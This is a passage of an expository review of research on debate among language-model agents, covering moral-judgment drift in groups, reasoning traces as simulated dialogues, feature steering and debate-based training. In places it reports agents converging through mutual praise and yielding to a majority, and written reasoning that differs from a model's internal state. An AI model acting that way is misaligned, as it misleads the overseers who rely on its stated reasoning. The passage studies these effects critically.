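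The study tested GPT-4.1 and five open models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the solo condition, an agent read a dilemma and rated how acceptable the decision was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus. Each copy then gave a rating that, according to its prompt, the others would not see.

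Groups rated direct harm for the greater good as more acceptable than solo agents did. In the statistical model for these personal dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. For example, if 30 per cent of solo ratings for a dilemma were above 4, about 44 per cent of group ratings would be. Discussion did not significantly change ratings when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch that causes a death.

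The shift appeared in all six models, although in GPT-4.1 it was significant only for groups of three. It was largest in Gemma 3, where the odds rose about fivefold. Groups of two and three did not differ significantly. Before discussion, even the most utilitarian model, QwQ, averaged 3.56 on personal dilemmas, which is on the unacceptable side of the scale.

In one published discussion, two agents judged a dilemma in which a parent in an occupied country must hand over one of two children to be killed, or both will die. The first agent rated the decision to choose a child 2, and the second rated it 3. Over the next turns their ratings rose to 4, 5 and then 6, and one agent privately gave a 7. The early increases came with a relevant argument, that the parent acts under extreme coercion. In later turns the agents mostly praised and repeated what they had already written, and neither made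 a sustained case for a lower rating. This looks like the drift in Okawa's model, where a small lean grows as agents follow one another.

The experiment can't show that the group caused the whole shift. Group members rated the decision after six rounds of discussion, but solo agents rated it once, without six rounds to reconsider. Hao and colleagues found that many agents change their answers on factual questions when they reconsider alone, and the same may be true of moral ratings.

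### The comparison with human groups

Earlier experiments had found a similar shift when people discussed moral dilemmas together. Keshmirian and colleagues didn't run human groups on the same task, so they can compare the direction of the shift with those experiments, but not its size. They cite Rokosz and colleagues (2025), who concluded that human groups become more utilitarian because they pay more attention to consequences. The groups cared about moral rules as much as individuals did and were no more willing to act.

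To look for the cause in models, Keshmirian and colleagues used dilemmas that separately vary whether an action has the best consequences and whether it breaks a rule. Averaged over all models, discussion significantly raised ratings only for actions that had the best consequences and broke no rule. This resembles the human pattern, but the result was barely statistically significant. Among individual models, GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when the benefit was large, while Llama 3.3 groups also became more accepting of some decisions with the worst outcomes.

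Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that groups of models resemble human groups on the surface but reach their judgments differently, such as by caring less about rules or by treating strangers and friends more equally. The evidence for more equal treatment is confusing. They write that groups became more impartial, but the significant results for individual models in their table are all negative, which would normally mean that the groups became less impartial. In tests that compared harmful actions with harmful inaction, Qwen3 and QwQ groups became more accepting of harmful actions, Qwen2.5 groups became less accepting, and Llama 3.3 groups hardly changed.

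### What counts as improvement

When people disagree about whether a text is harmful, a researcher has to merge their views before scoring a judge. Lin and colleagues divide human scores into safe (1–4), suspicious (5–6) and unsafe (7–10). If several reviewers scored a reply, the researchers average the scores in the band that most reviewers chose. Scores of 3, 4 and 8 therefore become 3.5, and the reviewer who saw serious harm has no effect on the label. If each band gets one vote, the final score is 5 or 6. This gives stable labels, but a critic that makes the same objection as the reviewer who gave the 8 counts as wrong.

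Merged labels also reward false certainty. Suppose 60 per cent of people find a decision acceptable and 40 per cent don't. A model that always answers "acceptable" will agree with a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time, the highest rate possible. A model that answers "acceptable" 60 per cent of the time reflects the split accurately but agrees with a random person only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent, of the time. Measured against the majority label, the first model is always right and the second is wrong 40 per cent of the time. A debate that makes a divided group unanimous can therefore raise the score while hiding an important disagreement that stakeholder critique tries to keep visible.

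The right measure depends on the use. A service that must answer or refuse each request needs one verdict, and its owner can count missed harm and needless refusals separately under a published policy. For a moral dilemma, a report of how opinions divide, with the reasons on each side, may be more useful than a consensus.

A designer can detect some faults even without an agreed answer. In the discussion about the two children, the agents' ratings were 2 and 3 after each had spoken once, but both were 6 after six turns each. The number of rounds has no bearing on whether the parent's choice is acceptable, so if more rounds change the verdict without adding new arguments, the designer has reason to distrust the result, whichever moral theory is correct.

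## Several voices inside one model's reasoning

Before its final answer, a reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace. The trace often reads like an argument in which the model proposes a step, objects to it, asks a question and tries something else, without being prompted to play different people. If such traces work like a debate, one model might get the benefit of several voices in a single reply. Some researchers instead train models on transcripts of debates among copies of a model.

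In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models outperform ordinary ones because their traces simulate an exchange between different perspectives. They call this a society of thought and, like the theorists of the dialogical self, trace the idea to Mead and Bakhtin. To support their argument, they counted conversational behaviour in traces, changed a model's internal activity, and trained small models on dialogue.

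### Counting questions and objections

Kim and colleagues collected answers to 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from four models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3, one of these four, and QwQ-32B shares one with Qwen2.5-32B, so the models in each pair differ mainly in their later training.

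Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the traces and counted four behaviours:

- Question and answer: the trace asks something and then answers it.
- Shift of perspective: the trace moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- Conflict: the trace disagrees with or corrects another view, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- Reconciliation: the trace combines conflicting views into one.

Reasoning models write longer traces, so any behaviour has more chances to occur in them. Kim and colleagues therefore compared models on the same problem and adjusted for log trace length. The table shows how many percentage points more likely the reasoning model's traces were to contain each behaviour more than once.

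| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B over Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shift of perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict | – | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 34.4 |

The paper's main text gives no estimate for conflict in DeepSeek-R1. The four ordinary models seldom showed any of these behaviours, whether they had 8 billion parameters or 671 billion. DeepSeek-R1 showed them more often on harder problems. In one chemistry problem, it corrected an assumption by noting that the substance was "cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", then considered other reactions. DeepSeek-V3 worked through the same problem without correcting itself and reached a wrong answer.

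Gemini's counts agreed fairly well with those of a human rater. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.63 for questions to 0.86 for conflicts. Gemini agreed more closely with GPT-5.2 than with the human on all four behaviours, so the two models may count behaviours in a similar way that differs somewhat from how people count them.

Kim and colleagues also asked Gemini how many voices each trace contained, what personality and expertise each voice had, and which voice each word belonged to. They tested Gemini on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with two to eight speakers, after removing the speakers' names and joining each debate into one block of text. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82 per cent of words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers, 76 per cent with three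 and 69 per cent with four.

This is a good test of whether Gemini can tell several voices apart. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't measure how often Gemini would split one person's changing thoughts into several voices. That mistake matters most here, because a single writer who tries an idea and rejects it might look like two people.

By this measure, the reasoning models' traces contained about three voices on average, compared with between one and two for the ordinary models. The reasoning models' voices also varied more in expertise, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and negative emotion), but less in conscientiousness. Kim and colleagues compared Gemini's descriptions of expertise with the human debaters' biographies and found a correlation of 0.55 between the two measures of diversity. They report no such check for personality. A voice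 that objects to another will probably score low on agreeableness, so the variety of personalities may partly reflect the number of conflicts.

The counts show that reasoning models question and correct themselves in writing much more than ordinary models do. A statistical analysis in the paper attributes part of their higher accuracy to this behaviour, but the same training could have produced both. An experiment would have to change the behaviour to test whether it improves the answers.

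### Amplifying one internal feature

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild this list by combining a few patterns from a large set. Researchers call these patterns features, and they work out what a feature responds to by collecting texts in which it is active. Steering means adding more of a feature's pattern to the activations, which can change what the model writes while the prompt stays the same.

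Kim and colleagues steered DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used an autoencoder with 32,768 features for the model's layer 15, and chose a feature as follows:

1. They took about 50 passages of ordinary text in which each feature was active.
2. A language model judged whether each passage came from a conversation.
3. They kept features for which more than half the passages did, and which tended to be active within the first four tokens of a sentence.
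4. From these they chose feature 30939, which responds to expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!". About 66 per cent of its passages were conversational, which put it in the top percentile of all features.

At every token, they then changed the activations by this formula:

*h′* = *h* + *s* × *d*

Here *h* is the original list of activations, *d* is the feature's pattern and *s* is the strength. A negative strength suppresses the feature.

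The model attempted 1,024 Countdown puzzles, combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy was 27.1 per cent without steering, 54.8 per cent at a strength of +10 and 23.8 per cent at −10. Stronger steering in either direction hurt accuracy. A language model marked the answers by whether the final value matched the target, and the paper does not mention a separate check that solutions used each number at most once.

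Amplifying the feature also made the traces more conversational. After adjustment for length, a trace contained about 2.2 more questions with answers, 1.2 more shifts of perspective and 1.1 more conflicts. The model also checked its results against the target about 5.8 more times per trace, and more often abandoned a failed approach or divided the problem into smaller goals.

To test whether steering any feature would have helped, Kim and colleagues also steered 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, each on 16 puzzles. Accuracy was 4.2 points higher with the conversational features than with the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). Feature 30939 raised accuracy by 27.7 points, so its effect was not typical of steering.

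The same control weakens the idea that simulating a conversation is what helped, because other conversational features should then have helped a good deal too. The randomly chosen ones only had to appear in conversations more often than the average feature, so a fairer test would use features as strongly conversational as feature 30939. Still, surprise may be what sets this feature apart, and it could prompt the model to look again at what it has just written. The word "Wait" helped Tsui's models in much the same way, apparently without making them treat their text as someone else's.

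### Conversation and checking

The feature may therefore drive checking and conversational style separately, with only the checking improving the answers. Kim and colleagues analysed how steering affected accuracy and found a direct effect of 0.228 and an indirect effect of 0.066, about 22 per cent of the total, through habits such as checking and setting smaller goals. The direct effect includes everything that didn't pass through the habits they measured. The analysis has no separate path for questions and conflicts between voices, so it doesn't test whether the conversation itself helped.

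The definitions make conversational behaviors hard to separate from problem-solving habits. A trace that rejects one approach and tries another can count as a shift of perspective in the first category and as backtracking in the second. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict between perspectives, but a careful person working alone would also write it on finding a mistake. A better-controlled experiment would give the model traces with the same checks and corrections, written either as a dialogue or in a single voice, and compare the final answers.

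Kim and colleagues also looked for evidence of several voices in the model's internal features. After adjusting for length, they found that traces from the steered model activated about 316 more distinct personality-related features and 391 more expertise-related ones. But the language model that sorted the features had labelled 15,436 of the 32,768 as related to expertise, including features for programming terms and financial concepts. A trace could activate more of these by trying more varied approaches, without containing more speakers.

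A trace also may not show how the model reached its answer. The model reads its own trace as it writes, so the text can influence the answer. But some of the computation happens in the activations and may never appear in words, and some of the written debate may not affect the answer. The written text can differ from the model's internal state, as it did when agents yielded to a majority in *Silent Dissent*. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

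### Training on dialogue and on monologue

The training experiments come closer to separating dialogue from correct reasoning. In the first, Kim and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a small model without training in following instructions, and trained it on Countdown by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. The reward was:

0.9 × (1 if the answer is correct) + 0.1 × (1 if the format is correct)

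Although this reward does not favour dialogue, the traces came to contain more questions with answers and more conflicts over 250 steps, while accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model needed fewer attempts. Reconciliation hardly increased, so the model mostly replaced one approach with another rather than combining them. By step 120, it was calling itself "we", and Gemini identified two voices, a methodical problem-solver and one that preferred trial and error.

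This training shows that dialogue can emerge when only correct answers earn a reward. Checking and backtracking also increased, however, so it doesn't establish that dialogue caused the correct answers. To test that, Kim and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write dialogues between two, three or four characters, and selected 600 that reached a correct solution. The larger model also wrote correct solutions to the same problems in a single voice. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the dialogues and another on the monologues, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. The table gives approximate accuracy on Countdown.

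| Model | Step | Dialogue first (%) | Monologue first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40 | 18 |

A Qwen model prepared with neither monologues nor dialogue had reached about 6 per cent accuracy at step 40. Preparation with monologues therefore added about 22 points by that step, and using dialogue instead added another 10. The two prepared Qwen models ended at nearly the same accuracy, so dialogue helped Qwen learn faster than monologues did but made little difference to its final accuracy. With Llama, the gap between the dialogue and monologue models grew to about 22 points by step 150.

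Both sets of examples cover the same problems and have correct final answers, but they may differ in more than the number of voices. In the published sample dialogue, the characters compute 5 × 4 = 20, notice that the target is 32, and start again. The sample monologue goes straight to the solution and confirms it. If these samples are typical, the dialogues also taught the model how to recover from a failed attempt. This could matter a great deal, since Tsui found that fine-tuning on traces rich in correction words greatly reduced a small model's blind spot. Comparing the dialogues with monologues that contain the same failed attempts and corrections would show how much the second speaker adds.

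In a last experiment, models learned to tell true political headlines from fabricated ones. Those already fine-tuned on Countdown dialogues learned faster than those without any fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues don't report how models fine-tuned on monologues did at this task, so the gain may come from practice at writing out reasoning in any form. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* in the listings of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, also gives only the comparison with models that had no fine-tuning.

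Together, the experiments are good evidence that training small models to question and correct themselves helps them reason, but weaker evidence that they need several voices to do it. The voices in a trace all come from one model, so a misconception from training will tend to affect them all. If reasoning models already do this kind of checking on their own, that would help explain why the reasoning agents in *The Cost of Consensus* seldom changed their answers in a debate.

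### Training separate agents on their own debates

Transcripts of a multi-agent debate show which answers remained at the end and how they changed. To fine-tune the model on these transcripts, a developer has to decide which answers count as good. Without an answer key, the obvious choice is the majority's final answer, but training on that could remove the differences between agents that made the debate useful.

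Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, try to preserve those differences by training each agent separately. The procedure, which they can repeat several times, is as follows:

1. They make several copies of one model to write first answers and several more to act as critics.
2. The first group answers each training problem. The critics then read a summary of the other agents' answers and write revised ones.
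3. A majority vote on the final answers stands in for the answer key.
4. Each agent in the first group learns only from its own first answers that match the vote.
5. Each critic learns from its own sequences of answers that ended on the voted answer. Some of these sequences started with a different answer and others had the voted one all along, and the developer sets the proportion of each.

The last step is meant to teach critics to correct wrong answers and leave good ones unchanged. The separate training sets are meant to keep the agents different. If one copy tends to solve problems by writing equations and another by trying numbers, each will learn more of its own method.

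Subramaniam and colleagues used three agents and 500 training problems per test. On competition mathematics, five cycles of training raised the accuracy of a team running on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, from 58.8 to 66.0 per cent, and that of a team running on Mistral 7B from 22.5 to 28.2 per cent. When they trained a single model on debate answers instead, its accuracy stopped improving after one cycle and then fell. They attribute this to its responses becoming less varied.

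The comparison supports separate training, but it can't show that diversity was the cause, because the team had separately trained critics and the single model did not. Maintaining several specialised models is also more expensive than maintaining one.

The method preserves different ways of reaching an answer better than it preserves different answers. Suppose two agents give the jacket's price as €80, a third gives the correct €75, and €80 wins the vote. The first two learn from their wrong answer as though it were correct, and the third agent's first answer goes unused. If this happens often enough with the same kind of problem, the first two will become more confident in the error.

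### Training one model towards agreement

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) use the majority's answer to train a single model. Their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), treats consistency as a goal in itself. They measure consistency as the share of several sampled answers that match the most common one. A model that gives €80 in six answers out of ten has a consistency of 60 per cent, whether or not €80 is correct.

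Samanta and colleagues had three copies of the model debate for one round, then sorted their final answers by whether they matched the majority. They tested four ways to train the model on the results. One trains it to imitate the majority's texts, and another has it practise and rewards it for reaching the majority's answer. The other two, which generally worked best, also use the dissenting texts as examples of what to avoid.

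One of these, direct preference optimisation, compares a majority text *y*⁺ with a dissenting text *y*⁻. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))])

π is the probability the model assigns to a text during training, π₀ is the probability it assigned before training, and β sets the strength of the preference. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the majority text twice as likely and the dissenting text half as likely, the bracket equals ln 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626, whether or not the majority's answer is correct.

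The table shows accuracy before and after this form of training for two of the four small models. The team's score comes from a vote after debate.

| Test | Llama 3B, one answer (%) | Llama 3B, team (%) | Llama 8B, one answer (%) | Llama 8B, team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 27.9 → 40.7 | 37.8 → 51.9 | 22.9 → 46.0 | 32.8 → 59.7 |
| GSM8K | 57.3 → 65.0 | 65.6 → 71.7 | 57.9 → 77.4 | 74.0 → 81.9 |
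| MathQA | 23.9 → 45.0 | 21.6 → 63.1 | 29.7 → 51.2 | 44.6 → 69.3 |

These are large gains for training without an answer key. With Phi, another of the four models, the same method left single-answer accuracy on MATH unchanged at 34.6 per cent and slightly lowered it on MathQA. Imitating the majority without learning from dissent helped most models little and lowered the larger Llama's team score on GSM8K from 74.0 to 66.3 per cent.

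Some of the gain may come from better-organised answers. Samanta and colleagues limited each answer to 256 tokens. Before training, the smallest model, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen, got only 5 per cent of the MathQA questions right with single answers. MathQA questions have five options, so if the model saw the options, it did much worse than guessing. It may often have run out of tokens or failed to state a choice. Training towards consensus would discourage such failures, because an unfinished answer can't match the majority. However, they report that improvements persisted when they tested models without the limit.

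Of the methods for training on debates discussed here, this one pushes the model most directly towards a single voice. In the jacket example, it would make the model less likely to write the text that reached €75. This approach makes sense when the majority is usually right, and accuracy rose here because it was right often enough. But when most copies share a misconception, the training strengthens it and penalises the reasoning that could have exposed it.

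Still, training towards agreement sometimes increased the team's lead over a single answer. For the larger Llama model, that lead rose from 9.9 to 13.7 points on MATH and from 14.9 to 18.1 on MathQA, though it fell from 16.1 to 4.6 on GSM8K. Samanta and colleagues also argue that debate provides a better training signal than a vote among independent answers, because it exposes the model to reasoning that responds to other reasoning.

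### Rewarding the right answer after a disagreement

*Learning from Self-Debate* avoids treating the majority as correct by using mathematics problems with known answers. Its method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, trains one model both to solve problems and to judge between competing solutions:

1. The model writes eight answers to a problem. A program gives each correct answer a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1.
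2. The training compares each reward with the average for that problem. If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Problems on which all eight are right or all are wrong give no such contrast, and the program drops them.
3. The program picks two answers for a debate, either at random or by taking one example each of the most common and second most common results.
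4. A new prompt presents one answer as the model's own and the other as another agent's. The model must list the conflicts, criticise the reasoning step by step, and switch only if the other answer is right.
5. The model writes four or eight replies to this prompt, and the program rewards them in the same way. The model then learns from both the first answers and the replies.

In the jacket example, the model might see one solution for €80 and one for €75, even if six of its eight answers had said €80. It can't count heads, because each side has one voice, and the reward goes to replies that end with €75. To explain why such training should help, *Learning from Self-Debate* takes Choi and colleagues' counting model, in which average belief stays constant, and adds a term for the agent's own criticism:

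expected new belief = old belief + δ/*S*

Here *S* is the total weight after the round, and δ is the weight that the criticism puts on the right answer beyond what the agent's old belief would have put there. Suppose an agent has weights of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, and reads five answers from similar agents. If its criticism adds a weight of 1 and puts 80 per cent of it on the right answer, δ is 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. The total weight becomes 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, and the expected belief rises from 60 to 61.8 per cent. With the same δ, the next round adds only 0.2/17, or 1.2 percentage points, because the total weight has grown. Meanwhile the agents' answers become more alike, which makes a vote less effective. The theory therefore predicts an early gain followed by a plateau or decline.

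The experiments compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. Five copies of each trained model voted once on their first answers and again after one round of debate. The table gives average accuracy across four sets of mathematics problems, with debate pairs chosen by frequency.

| Model | Ordinary training, vote → debate (%) | Self-debate training, vote → debate (%) |
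|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 → 33.6 | 34.1 → 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 → 52.9 | 54.2 → 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 → 53.6 | 56.7 → 61.6 |

Debate adds almost nothing to the vote after ordinary training, much as Choi and colleagues found, but it adds between 1.7 and 4.9 points after self-debate training. Extra computing is unlikely to be the whole reason, because a Qwen3-4B model with 125 steps of self-debate training scored 55.8 per cent after debate, compared with 52.9 for one with 200 steps of ordinary training.

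The agents also became better at choosing when to revise their answers. With Qwen3-4B, the average share of answers that changed from right to wrong during a debate fell from 3.3 to 2.2 per cent, while the share that changed from wrong to right rose from 5.3 to 9.4 per cent. Reading others' reasoning had done little to improve this skill in the untrained agents that Hao and colleagues tested.

The averages give a few problems a lot of influence. Two of the four test sets come from the AIME competition and contain only 30 problems each, but each counts as much as MATH500, which has 500. On MATH500, debate changed the self-debate models' scores by only −1.1 to +0.3 points. The debates also produced ten answers per problem, while the votes used five. In a separate evaluation of Qwen3-8B on MATH500, a vote among four independent answers scored 88.4 per cent and debate scored 88.2 per cent. Self-debate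 training clearly improves debate, but these results don't show that debate is now a better use of computing than voting.

Performance generally rose over the first rounds and then declined, as the theory predicts. On MATH500, debate could reduce performance from the start. In one example, the agents had to simplify (−*k* + 4) + (−2 + 3*k*), which gives 2*k* + 2. One agent went on to find the coefficient of *k*, which wasn't required, and gave 2 as its answer. As the debate continued, more agents switched to the wrong answer. Wrong first answers in this case study averaged 7,121 tokens and right ones 2,227, so the mistaken reasoning made up most of what the agents read.

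### Whether the voices remain different

Self-debate training produces one model, so the agents in a later debate differ only through chance and what they read. The gain from voting indirectly shows whether the model's answers have become more uniform, since a vote among identical answers would be no better than a single answer. For Qwen3-8B, voting raised the average score by 5.3 points after ordinary training and by 8.7 after self-debate training. For Qwen3-4B the gains were 5.1 and 7.8 points, and for Qwen2.5-3B, 5.4 and 5.1. Self-debate training evidently left enough variety for a vote to correct errors, and in the two larger models voting helped more than it did after ordinary training.

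A model with self-debate training can also debate with other kinds of model. In a team of three Qwen3-4B agents and two Qwen2.5-3B agents, all with this training, debate raised accuracy from 50.4 to 55.4 per cent. In a similar team with ordinary training, it rose from 49.9 to 52.4 per cent. Five Qwen3-4B agents with self-debate training reached 57.7 per cent, so the weaker partners still lowered the mixed team's accuracy.

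The method needs an answer key during training, which limits its use for the judgments that stakeholder critics are supposed to inform. *Learning from Self-Debate* took models trained on mathematics and tested them on the human preference labels that Choi and colleagues had used. They scored 48.9 per cent after debate, up from 40.9 with ordinary training but still no better than guessing. A developer could train on majority verdicts instead of an answer key, as Samanta and colleagues do, but on a question such as whether to cap rents, that would teach the model to stop producing the minority's objection.
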